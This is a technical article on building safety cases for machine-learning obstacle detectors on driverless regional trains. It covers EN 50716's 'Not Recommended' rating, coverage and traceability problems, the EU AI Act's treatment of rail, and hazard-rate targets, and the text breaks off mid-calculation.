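# Applying railway and management-system safety standards to machine-learning components

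## Safety cases and learned obstacle detection on trains

A safety case is the documented argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. European railways require one before new safety equipment enters service. Engineers developed the method for relays, electronics and hand-written software, where an assessor can trace a written requirement to the circuit or lines of code that fulfil it. Driverless trains on ordinary track also need software that detects people on the rails ahead. This software is usually a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. No line of its code corresponds to the requirement "detect a person", so those who build or assess the safety case must find other grounds for believing that the component will meet it.

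### What the driver sees

The European Train Control System (ETCS), the common European signalling and train-protection system, keeps trains apart. It sends each train a limit on how far and how fast it may go, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. ETCS does not detect a cow, a fallen tree or a child on the track, so the railway relies on the driver to see them. The driver also watches for many other hazards and signals. Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2023), a catalogue from the European Union's rail research partnership, began with 59 situations that a driverless train's sensors might have to handle and condensed them into 21. These include people and livestock on or near the track, lineside signals, fires on the embankment, flooding, broken or buckled rails and damaged overhead wires. The train must also slow down when visibility drops, as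 a driver would.

Drivers often cannot avoid hitting an obstacle, because a train at speed needs hundreds of metres to stop. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

Railways rate automation by Grade of Automation (GoA), from 0, driving on sight with no automation, to 4. At GoA2 the train drives itself between stops while a driver at the front supervises. At GoA3 there is no driver at the front, but an attendant rides along to work the doors and deal with emergencies. At GoA4 no staff need be aboard. The step from GoA2 to GoA3 matters most for obstacle detection, because from GoA3 on nobody is watching the track.

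Driverless metro lines opened in Kobe and Lille in the 1980s, but they are of limited use as a precedent for autonomous trains. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, who work for the French national railway safety authority, explain in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* that a driverless metro depends on matching equipment on the train and along the line, whereas an autonomous train is meant to run on existing track without modification. Regional lines are also much messier than metros, with ageing infrastructure, mixed freight and passenger traffic, no physical barrier beside the rails and frequent unprotected level crossings (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026, *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*).

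A metro is safe largely because people cannot easily get onto its track. Its record therefore contains few occasions when a real obstacle is present and the detector must report it in time. Forty years of safe metro operation are good evidence that fences and platform doors work, but provide very little evidence that a detector would. Thomas and Conrad likewise conclude that existing driverless metros are not comparable enough to serve as the reference system, and that only selected safety objectives carry over.

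### From camera to brake

Obstacle detection on a train uses cameras of several focal lengths, infrared cameras, sometimes radar, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The sensor data go to a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A typical network outputs a list of boxes, each with a position and a score between 0 and 1, and the software reports an object when the score passes a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the detector misses fewer people, but the train also brakes for more shadows. Thomas and Conrad include among the usual safety goals both recognizing dangerous objects and people in the train's clearance envelope, the space its body will pass through, and avoiding unjustified emergency braking.

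After an object is detected, further software decides how the train reacts. In the version published by the German project AutomatedTrain, which Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company coordinates, the train compares each detected object with a digital map, so that a mast or a platform edge does not count as an obstacle. A processing module works out which zone the object is in and the braking distance to it, sounds the horn and, depending on the zone, requests the service brake or the emergency brake. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), the emergency request bypasses ETCS and goes straight to the vehicle control system, which shortens the reaction time and reduces the approval effort.

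Whether a detector's error is dangerous depends on how the train responds to the output. Boucault and colleagues describe a simplified detector that classifies what it sees as no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. Human, animal, tree and rock all trigger emergency braking, while smoke makes the train accelerate to the maximum permitted speed, presumably to get clear of a fire. If the detector mistakes a person for a tree, the train still brakes, but if it mistakes a person for smoke, the train speeds up towards them. An overall accuracy figure does not distinguish between these mistakes, so it is of little use to a safety case. For the same reason, railway authorities authorise the whole vehicle, including the detector, rather than the detector alone.

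### Training in place of coding

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. Boucault and colleagues observe that if the rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed, the software will produce the expected result. An assessor can check each of these three conditions. Correct execution guarantees much less for a trained network. In supervised learning, the usual method for perception, people first label a large collection of images with the right answers. The training program then runs the network on each image, compares the output with the label, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers choose the network's structure, the data and the training procedure, but they do not choose the parameter values, which determine most of the network's behaviour.

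Thomas and Conrad point out that it is practically impossible to trace a parameter value back to a particular requirement. Part of the requirement itself also now exists only implicitly, in the data. If the labelled images contain almost no people crouching at dusk, the training has hardly covered them, even though the written specification does. Reading the code will not reveal this gap, so testers have to look for it in the corresponding slice, the subset of test encounters that share a condition. Such a gap is an AI safety concern, a property specific to AI that may make a system unsafe. Other examples are label errors and data drift, in which the scenes or sensors gradually change after training until the network's input is unlike anything it was trained on.

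### A driverless regional train

As an example, a train runs at GoA3 under ETCS, at up to 80 km/h, on an unfenced single-track regional line with level crossings. An attendant rides in the passenger saloon and does not watch the track. Cameras and a lidar at the front feed a trained network that detects obstacles. The detector's only task is to report people and large objects, such as a car, a cow or a fallen tree, in the space the train will pass through, early enough for the train to stop. It does not read signals, and it need not distinguish a cow from a car, because the train brakes for both.

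To detect an obstacle early enough, the network must recognise it before the train is within its stopping distance. That distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* is the time between the obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking hold, and *a* is the deceleration. If *t* is 2 seconds and *a* is 1 m/s², the stopping distance is about 84 metres at 40 km/h and 290 metres at 80 km/h. Doubling the speed therefore more than triples the distance at which the network has to detect a person, and at that distance the person covers far fewer pixels of the image. Success at depot speed is therefore only weak evidence for a claim about line speed.

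The detector's probability of failure on demand is the share of encounters in which it fails to report the obstacle in time. This figure means little without the operational design domain (ODD), the stated speeds, weather, light and track types in which the system is meant to work. A requirement is verifiable if evidence could show whether it is met. "In daylight and dry weather, the detector shall report a standing adult on the track at 290 metres or more in at least a stated share of encounters" is verifiable once the share is specified, whereas "The detector shall be reliable" is too vague to verify.

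### Who writes the safety case, and under which standards

The developer writes the safety case. For the regional train, the detector's supplier would write a safety case for the product, and the train's manufacturer would build that into the case for the vehicle. The safety case states restrictions as application conditions, which are duties for whoever uses the product, such as cleaning the camera windows daily or keeping below 60 km/h in fog. An independent safety assessor, a person or body separate from the developer, judges whether the argument holds, and the authority that authorises the vehicle takes this judgement into account. The procedure is based on a principle of European railway law that Boucault and colleagues call non-regression, under which a new or modified subsystem must not lower the overall safety level of the railway.

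Four standards come up repeatedly in such a safety case. The first three are European railway standards, and the fourth is an international standard that covers every industry.

| Standard | What it governs | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 | The lifecycle of a railway system, from first concept to decommissioning | Hazard analysis, safety requirements and proof that the system meets them, stage by stage |
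| EN 50716 | The development of railway software | Documented requirements, design, code and tests, with more rigour for more critical functions |
| EN 50129 | Safety-related electronic systems for signalling | A safety case with a set structure, and the conditions for accepting it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation that develops or uses AI | An AI management system: policies, roles and processes that an auditor can certify |

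EN 50129 formally covers signalling, but developers of other railway electronics commonly borrow its structure. The railway standards grade rigour by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from SIL 1 to the strictest, SIL 4, with Basic Integrity for software functions below SIL 1. Each SIL corresponds to a band of tolerable hazard rates, which are the highest acceptable rates of a hazard per hour of operation. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such levels because it covers how a company works, and a certified company can still build a detector that misses people in fog.

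### Three kinds of evidence

Process evidence concerns how people did the work. For example, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) reports that the project's partners drew up the architecture and requirements in line with phases 1 to 5 of EN 50126, and that TÜV Süd assessed them as independent safety assessor. This is a reason to think that the requirements are sound, but not that a finished detector meets them, because phase 5 comes before anyone builds the system.

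A trustworthiness indicator is a measured property, such as data coverage, robustness or an explainability score, that serves as a sign that a component can be relied on. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on robustness, called a robustness certificate. For a network *f* and an image *x*, the certificate is a number *c* such that no disturbance *δ* smaller than *c* changes the output, so *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*). The certificate does not show that the output is correct, and a network that fails to detect a person in *x* can still have a large *c*.

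Direct behavioural evidence is the observed results of a component doing its actual task in conditions representative of its use. *Results of automatically stabling* (Europe's Rail, 2026) reports that in Dutch trials of automatic stabling, the parking of empty trains, the train consistently stopped at least the set safety distance of 15 metres from buffer stops and other trains. In static tests at Amersfoort, a person standing in the zone beside the track caused a speed reduction. These results are direct evidence for stabling, but most of them would not be for the regional train at 80 km/h, because the test conditions do not represent its use.

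### Where things stand in late 2026

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, wrote in September 2026 that railways apply AI only where safety does not depend on it, and gave an obstacle on the rails as a case where nobody uses it. The largest German trial, AutomatedTrain, supports this claim. In December 2025 Digitale Schiene Deutschland stated that the project planned no safety-relevant functions using AI or machine learning, and cited current standards as the reason. The prototype does not classify objects and reacts to all of them in the same way. Its use case excludes passengers and level crossings and limits speed to 40 km/h. Siemens Mobility's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* presents the result as proof that fully automated driving "in open rail systems" is feasible. According to the project's handbook, however, the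 driverless runs were planned for the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre, while a second detector, from Bosch, travelled on the Stuttgart suburban network in shadow mode, observing the track without controlling the train.

The Czech railcar EDITA is an awkward case for the Alstom statement. The converted railcar belongs to the signalling company AŽD and carries passengers on the open line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. DW's *Europe's first driverless train launched in Czech Republic* (2025) reported that it uses AI to detect obstacles and to control traction and braking. From April to early October 2025, it covered more than 3,000 kilometres with passengers, at up to 60 km/h. AŽD says it stopped only for real obstacles, including a herd of sheep, a hare, a doe and a car that had ignored a level-crossing signal.

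This is direct evidence of how the system behaves on the right sort of railway, but there is not much of it. Covering 3,000 kilometres takes 50 hours at top speed and perhaps twice that at realistic speeds. The list of stops is short, and it cannot show how many obstacles the system missed.

In August 2025 Czech law still required a driver on board, according to Expats.cz's *Europe's first driverless train makes debut in Czechia* (2025). AŽD (2026) now describes EDITA as running "in GoA3 mode" in regular passenger service. If a driver still rides at the front, that phrase refers to the software's mode of operation, and the driver remains the last safeguard against a missed obstacle. The Alstom statement is still more or less correct in that case, but it is out of date if the driver has gone.

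DLR, the German Aerospace Center, has announced a newer project, RemODtrAIn, which will equip an ICE 4 high-speed train for remote control in a depot, with AI-based obstacle detection as a support system. Plans for passenger lines are more ambitious. AŽD wants daily autonomous operation on a second regional line, from Čížkovice to Obrnice, by 2030. Europe's Rail hopes to have made fully driverless trains possible on main lines by the same year.

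## What railway standards and EU law now say about machine learning

Current standards do not prohibit machine learning in safety-relevant functions, although Digitale Schiene Deutschland cited them as the reason for keeping it out of those functions in AutomatedTrain. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, rates machine learning "Not Recommended" for functions at SIL 1 and above. A developer may still use it after explaining why in writing, and an independent assessor can then accept or reject the explanation. EU law leaves the matter almost entirely to railway rules for now.

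### The rating in EN 50716

EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), is a standard from CENELEC, the European standards committee for electrical engineering. It replaced separate standards for signalling software and on-board software. Countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw national standards that conflict with it. New projects can no longer use the replaced standards, although developers may still reuse software they wrote under them.

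Much of the standard consists of tables in its Annex A. Each row is a technique, each column is a level from Basic Integrity to SIL 4, and each cell holds one of five marks.

| Mark | Meaning | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| M | Mandatory | Use the technique |
| HR | Highly recommended | Use it, or record the reasons for using something else |
| R | Recommended | Consider it, usually as part of a package |
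| - | No recommendation for or against | Nothing in particular |
| NR | Positively not recommended | Avoid it, or record the reasons for using it |

Row 13 of Table A.3, which covers software architecture, is "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". It has a dash for Basic Integrity and NR for SIL 1 to SIL 4, so arguing a function down from one SIL to another doesn't change the mark.

Backward recovery, forward recovery and dynamic reconfiguration, three conventional techniques in the same table, have the same marks as machine learning. In backward recovery, a program that detects a fault resets itself to an earlier saved state and continues. Engineers have used such methods for decades. They probably have the same marks because, as with machine learning, it is hard to establish in advance what the software will do. CENELEC uses NR as a warning about verification and did not create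 it for AI.

### What the assessor may accept

The developer must put the reasons for using machine learning in the Software Quality Assurance Plan, which sets out how the project will control its work, or in another document that the plan refers to. CENELEC gives no template or acceptance criteria for these reasons. For SIL 1 to SIL 4, the supplier or the customer must also appoint an Assessor who is organisationally independent of everyone else on the project. The Assessor judges only the software, not the whole safety case under EN 50129.

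Developers of conventional software can avoid most of this argument by choosing a combination of techniques that CENELEC has approved in advance. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, an approved combination for the architecture is defensive programming (code that checks its own data for plausibility), fully defined interfaces, a structured methodology and one more technique from a list of seven. The Assessor "shall accept" the techniques in an approved combination "as valid" and checks only that the developer has applied them correctly. Machine learning is in none of the approved combinations. If a developer can justify a different set of techniques, the Assessor "may find this acceptable".

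Because of the word "may", two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same detector without either breaching the standard. This is a commercial risk as well as a technical one, because the supplier has already paid for the data and training by the time a detector is ready for assessment. There is a formal opportunity to learn the Assessor's position earlier, because at SIL 1 to SIL 4 the Validator, who confirms that the software suits its intended use, must agree the validation plan with the Assessor. A supplier of a learned component would do well to settle the reasons for row 13 at the same time.

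At Basic Integrity most of these difficulties disappear, because row 13 has no recommendation either way and the standard does not require an Assessor. But under clause 4.3 the project must decide the level for the system as a whole, on the basis of risk, so it cannot simply declare that an obstacle detector needs only Basic Integrity. On the regional train, a person the detector misses has no other protection unless the designers add some. If they do, well-separated parts of the system can have different levels, and the network might be in a part with a lower level.

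### The four unsolved challenges

CENELEC explains the NR rating in Annex C.3, which is informative, meaning that it contains guidance but no requirements. It first separates the parts of a learned component that engineers can develop in the usual way from the part that they cannot. Programmers write the training algorithm, the underlying platform software and the code that runs the network. If the function has a SIL, they would need to develop the network's code and the training algorithm in line with the relevant requirements of EN 50716. This is already demanding for a supplier who trains with a public open-source framework, because it was not written to a railway standard. The remaining part is the set of trained parameters. CENELEC lists four challenges with these and is not confident that anyone can solve them with existing techniques or with those now under development.

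The training data must be complete enough that the train is sufficiently unlikely to meet a situation they do not represent. Machine learning is useful where nobody can write the requirement as a truth table, so no list of situations exists to check the data against. A claim of completeness therefore has to be statistical, and it depends on how well the data correspond to the real line. For example, a million images from a fenced suburban railway would not help much in recognising a cow on a rural single track.

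**Verification of the trained software.** Verifiers conventionally combine tests with static analysis, which examines code without running it. According to Annex C.3, neither works properly on trained software, because its structure cannot be analysed. Testers cannot know how much of the software their tests have covered, and cannot make up for gaps in the tests by inspecting it.

**Validation of an approximated function.** Training produces a function that generalises beyond the examples, so a good detector recognises a cow it has never seen. The validator has to check that the network "has learned the correct function", and a high test score may not be enough to show this. If nearly all the people in the training images are standing at level crossings, the network could learn to associate people with the road surface and barriers. It could then score well on test images from the same collection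 but miss a person walking on open track.

**Adversarial inputs and missing causality.** A small change to a picture can make a network assign it to a completely different category. CENELEC attributes this partly to networks learning statistical correlations between input and output rather than causal relations. Deliberate attacks are a security matter, which EN 50716 leaves to other standards. But the sensitivity matters even without an attacker, because a wet lens or low sun also alters the pixels, and the developer has no causal account of the network from which to predict the effect.

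CENELEC concluded in 2023 that no generally recognised good practice had yet emerged for verifying and validating such software. This committee judgement does not prove that the challenges are insoluble, and meeting them is a matter of degree. The first requires unrepresented situations to be "sufficiently" unlikely, and a narrow ODD, such as one line in dry daylight, contains fewer of them. Still, a developer who justifies the use of machine learning but ignores one of the four challenges gives the Assessor an obvious ground for refusal.

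### Why one image can cover nearly all the code

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) describes problems of traceability, coverage and verification that arise when aviation developers apply conventional software standards to a neural network. The same three problems arise under EN 50716.

Traceability is the most serious of them on paper, because EN 50716 highly recommends it at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and makes it mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A developer can use an NR technique by giving written reasons, but a mandatory technique allows no such exception. Row 13 may therefore be a smaller obstacle to a SIL 4 detector than the traceability row in Table A.9, even though the traceability row does not mention AI. CENELEC describes traceability fairly broadly, as the degree to which people can establish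 a relationship between products of the development process. A developer who cannot trace "detect a standing adult at 290 metres" to particular parameters can still trace it to a data specification, a set of labelled images and a set of test results. One proposal is to divide the ODD into small units and trace requirements to those. The Assessor must again judge whether this is enough at SIL 3 or SIL 4.

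Coverage is the share of a program that the tests have exercised. Statement coverage counts the lines that have run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that the tests have reached. These figures are informative for conventional software because different behaviour usually comes from different code. For example, if a brake controller has separate branches for wet and dry rails and the tests never run the wet-rail branch, the coverage report will show that branch as untested.

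A neural network has very little code of this sort. Consider a layer that slides 64 small filters over a grid of 100 by 100 positions, where each position holds 64 numbers. Each filter covers 3 by 3 positions and so has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The whole layer has 64 × 576 = 36,864 weights, and one image requires about 369 million multiplications. Yet the program is only a few nested loops around a single line, which multiplies a weight by an input and adds the product to a running total:

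*total = bias + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₇₆x₅₇₆*

A second line then replaces each negative total with zero, which is the layer's only decision. A single image produces 640,000 totals in this layer, and in practice some will be negative and some positive, so the image exercises both outcomes. The other layers work in much the same way. The remaining code mostly turns scores into boxes, and an image with a visible person in it will run most of that code. After one such image, statement and branch coverage are close to 100%.

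The coverage figure does not measure whether the detector works. If an engineer replaced all 36,864 weights with random numbers, the network could no longer detect anything, but the program would run the same lines on the same image and the coverage report would hardly change.

Coverage of a network is either trivially easy or impossible to achieve, depending on the criterion. Path coverage, a stricter criterion that EN 50716 also lists, counts every distinct route through a program. If each of the 640,000 totals can be either negative or positive, this one layer has up to 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ routes, a number with more than 190,000 digits. Many of those routes can never occur, but the rest are still too many to test.

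At SIL 1 to SIL 4, EN 50716 requires developers to quantify coverage, but allows them to use criteria other than the listed ones if they justify the choice. CENELEC already accepts this for software built from graphical or formal models. In its guidance on modelling, it describes the usual criteria as very specific to conventional programming languages and asks developers to define others. For the regional train, a sensible candidate would be the share of ODD conditions, such as combinations of distance, light and posture, in which testers have tried the detector.

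The verification problem is that a passed test supports a weaker conclusion about a neural network than about conventional code. EN 50716 highly recommends equivalence classes at every SIL. The tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program treats alike and tries a few from each. If a program compares the speed with a limit of 80 km/h, a test at 50 is also good evidence about 51, because the same instructions handle both, and the tester can confirm this by reading the code. With a detector, the tester may regard "adults standing on the track in daylight" as a class, but the network is not guaranteed to treat its members alike. It may detect one such adult and miss another in a grey coat. The developer therefore needs many more tests for a network, chosen to permit a statistical argument.

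Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless concluded that developers can meet all the objectives of the aviation standards for a low-criticality system, under certain assumptions about how they develop it. Aviation's software standard does not require code coverage at its lower levels. EN 50716 is also less strict at lower levels, and makes no recommendation on code coverage for individual components at Basic Integrity. The result is encouraging for Basic Integrity functions, but it does not apply to a detector with a SIL.

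### The 2026 draft amendment

In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716, prA1:2026, that deals entirely with AI. The draft does not give AI a less restrictive rating. BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal, explains that standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields are still immature, which makes it hard to bring AI into EN 50716 "with less restrictive provisions". *Railway Applications*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, also describes the amendment as guidance that adds no new technical requirements.

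Most of the new guidance concerns AI tools that help people write software, including generative AI that drafts code, test cases or documentation. *Railway Applications*, the standards distributor iTeh's entry for the draft, limits Table A.3 to the architecture of run-time functions, meaning software that operates while the train is running. The table would not directly apply to support tools, or to the production of source code or application data. An engineer could therefore use an AI assistant to write conventional brake software without row 13 applying. The requirements for support tools and for the finished code would still apply.

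A trained network that detects people from a moving train is a run-time function, whatever its supplier calls the weights. Under the new wording, a supplier could argue that the weights are "application data", the standard's term for the settings that adapt generic software to a particular installation, and that row 13 therefore doesn't apply. This would be a poor reading, because the draft exempts the production of such data, for instance when an AI tool helps to prepare a digital track map.

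The part on tools also matters to a supplier who uses a cloud service to label a detector's training images automatically. In EN 50716, tools belong to class T3, one of three classes, if their output can contribute, even indirectly, to the executable software or its data. An automatic labelling tool appears to fit this class, because its labels affect the detector's weights. The draft advises developers who use cloud tools to record the versions of any changing models and data sets, and to consider keeping local copies. Without such records, a supplier who retrains the detector two years later may get different labels for the same images and be unable to find out why.

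The draft keeps the four challenges with small changes of wording, but drops a sentence from 2023 that described AI components as confined to industries without rigorous software verification. That sentence was an observation about the market, so removing it does not ease any requirement.

CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to respond to the draft. iTeh gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date. Until the amendment appears, the 2023 text is the one to cite in a safety case. The draft carries a warning against referring to it as a European Standard.

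### Classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

EN 50716 has one row for all of machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a cross-industry technical report, makes finer distinctions. It classifies AI technology by how well engineers can assure it and, separately, by what it does in the system.

The answer to the first question is one of three classes. AI technology is in Class I if developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards are not enough alone, but developers can identify further methods that would give it the properties it needs. It is in Class III if no one can yet identify a sufficient set of such methods. The usage level describes the technology's role, so the same network can have different levels on different trains.

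| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the regional train |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A detector whose output applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network that warns staff of a dirty camera window |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automatic decisions | A tool that generates code for the brake logic |
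| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function cannot make automatic decisions | A tool that generates code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Energy-saving software that changes the train's speed |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough not to affect it | Passenger announcements |

The example detector is at A1, the most demanding level, but its class is debatable. A supplier will want to present it as Class II, with a list of methods for data, training and testing that together reduce the risk enough. An assessor who reads Annex C.3 literally might reply that no such list exists yet, which would make the detector Class III. Restricting the ODD can help the supplier, because methods that don't reduce the risk enough across all weather and speeds may do so for a slow train in daylight.

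A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a detector to TR 5469. The report is still useful in the written reasons for row 13, because it gives the developer and the assessor shared terms for their disagreement. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements, and has separate parts planned for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025, and iTeh's entry for the railway amendment of April 2026 lists TR 5469 as the related document. A safety case that cites TS 22440 should give the part and the draft or edition.

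### How the AI Act treats trains

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and imposes duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Trains come under one of those laws, Directive 2016/797 on the interoperability of the rail system.

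*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or automation do not qualify unless their failure would be dangerous. The detector meets both tests. Its supplier could not avoid this classification by describing it as mere automation, because a failure could kill someone.

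A high-risk classification does not bring the usual long list of duties for trains, because the Act treats the two sections of Annex I differently. Its requirements generally apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices. Section B mostly covers transport and includes Directive 2016/797, along with the laws on aircraft and road vehicles. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk systems in Section B products: the classification rule, a new article on testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which are largely amendments to other laws and closing provisions.

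The Act will eventually affect trains through one of those amendments, Article 106, which obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rail rules about AI safety components. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, event logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. At present, a supplier does not have to prove to anyone that its train detector complies with these articles, and no authority can require a complete AI Act conformity file for it. Railway law will introduce the duties, and the supplier will meet them as part of the vehicle's authorisation.

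Nobody has fixed a date for this. The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B and required the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. For Section B products in general, the preamble says only that such requirements will follow "in due course". The regulation also postponed until 2 August 2028 the Act's own rules for high-risk systems in Annex I products, including the classification rule, so the detector will not formally be high-risk before then. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, likewise expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

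The new Article 60a may be the change with the most immediate practical value. It lets member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products. To do so, a state must adopt a framework with detailed requirements and notify the Commission before using it, and the tests must still comply with railway law. This could give developers of a detector a recognised way to collect evidence on open track before authorisation. The Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise the development and testing of new systems, are less useful for now, because they are open to Section B products only to the extent that the sector's own law already includes the Act's requirements.

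EN 50716 is likely to be affected when rail law incorporates the AI Act's requirements. CENELEC wrote it at the Commission's request, and one of its annexes relates it to the essential requirements of Directive 2016/797. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and its sector's own law together. Such a standard could cover data and documentation in much more detail than row 13 does. It might not include a failure rate, because Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure.

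## Setting the safety target for an obstacle detector

Neither EN 50716 nor the AI Act gives a failure rate for an obstacle detector, so the developer has to derive one from the risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), known as the common safety method, sets out how to assess the risk of significant changes to the railway, and removing the person who watches the track is such a change. For each hazard, the developer can show that the risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar reference system, or by estimating the risk explicitly.

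### Why explicit estimation is usually the only route left

A code of practice is a recognised set of rules that controls a hazard if engineers follow it, so they do not need to calculate the risk. *D8.3* (Foreste and Viacava, 2025), a safety analysis for Europe's Rail, examined the software modules that drive a GoA3 or GoA4 train. It could use a code of practice for overspeeding, because the ETCS specifications already describe a system that prevents it. It could not do so for most hazards, because no code covers GoA3 or GoA4 in a complex railway environment and the existing codes are written for trains with a driver in the cab. The analysis leaves out perception, but the same problem applies there, because Thomas and Conrad found no universal rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry.

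A reference system must have a proven safety record, and its functions, interfaces and operating conditions must be similar to those of the new system. Foreste and Viacava looked for a reference system but ended up not using one. They consulted the safety analyses of driverless metros only for ideas. The only remaining candidate for obstacle detection is the human driver, whose performance is hard to measure.

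In explicit risk estimation, the analyst works out how severe the accident would be, how often the hazard can therefore be allowed to occur, and what else might prevent the accident. Foreste and Viacava had to use this method for most of their hazards. The estimate may be qualitative or quantitative, and they set a numerical target only where one was necessary. An obstacle detector needs a numerical target for testers to compare its results against, but that target is only as reliable as the estimates used to set it.

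### Hazard rates and SILs

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the band of tolerable hazard rate (THR) for each SIL. The last column converts each band into years of continuous operation.

| SIL | THR per hour, for one function | One hazard in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

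The analyst derives the SIL from the rate, and the SIL determines how rigorously the developer must work. A detector that turns out to miss one obstacle in a million hours does not qualify for SIL 1 on that basis alone, because its developer may have used none of the methods that SIL 1 calls for.

The common safety method also contains harmonised design targets for technical failures that could lead directly to an accident. The target is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour if the accident would affect very few people and kill at least one, such as running over a walker. It is 10⁻⁹ if the accident could kill several people, such as hitting a lorry on a level crossing and derailing. Foreste and Viacava start from these figures and then give credit for barriers, which are independent safeguards that can still prevent the accident when the function fails.

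The developer and the independent safety assessor of an obstacle detector first have to agree on what to count. The most useful quantity is probably the number of obstacles missed per hour, because a detector that cannot detect obstacles for an hour on an empty line harms nobody. This quantity requires a definition of a miss.

### What counts as a miss

The stopping distance supplies the definition. At 80 km/h and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the regional train needs about 290 metres. Wet rails reduce the deceleration, however, and a safety case has to use a value on which the operator can rely. With 0.7 m/s² the distance at 80 km/h grows to about 400 metres. Suppose that the operator also wants to raise the line speed to 100 km/h, which is 27.8 m/s. With a reaction time of 2 seconds, the stopping distance is then

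27.8 × 2 + 27.8² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 56 + 551 ≈ 610 metres.

The 2 seconds have to cover detection, the decision to brake and the build-up of braking force. The detector therefore fails in an encounter if a person or large object in the train's path is visible from 610 metres and the detector does not report it early enough for braking force to build up by the time the train is 551 metres away. A report at 400 metres counts as a failure but is still useful, because the train can sound its horn and will hit the obstacle more slowly.

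Some obstacles appear too late for any detector to prevent a collision. If someone steps onto the track 300 metres ahead of the train, the train will still be travelling at about 75 km/h when it reaches them, even if the detector reacts perfectly. The developer should leave such cases out of the detector's probability of failure on demand but keep them in the risk analysis of the whole train. Otherwise an assessor could count unavoidable collisions as detector failures, or a supplier could attribute the detector's misses to conditions on the line.

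Few published detection ranges come near 610 metres. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026), the report on the Dutch stabling trials, gives 50 to 70 metres for people in a shunting yard in good daylight. By the same formula, a train with a 60-metre range could run at about 28 km/h. CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains* reports ranges of up to 1,000 metres for the EU project SMART, but range alone does not show how many people the system would miss at that distance. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, excluded high-speed trains from their design because they expected obstacle detection to work reliably only up to 120 km/h.

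### Why accuracy per image is the wrong measure

Developers of neural networks usually report accuracy, the share of images in a collection that the network gets right. A hazard rate is a number of events per hour, so comparing 99% accuracy with a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour requires knowing how many obstacles the train meets and how errors in single images add up. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, and conclude that this falls short of the hazard rates for SILs. They may well be right that current models fall short, but the accuracy figures alone do not show it.

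Suppose a camera takes 10 images a second, and an obstacle appears once every 10,000 hours and stays in view for 10 seconds. In 10,000 hours the camera takes 360 million images, of which 100 show the obstacle. A detector that never reports anything would classify 99.99997% of the images correctly and miss every obstacle.

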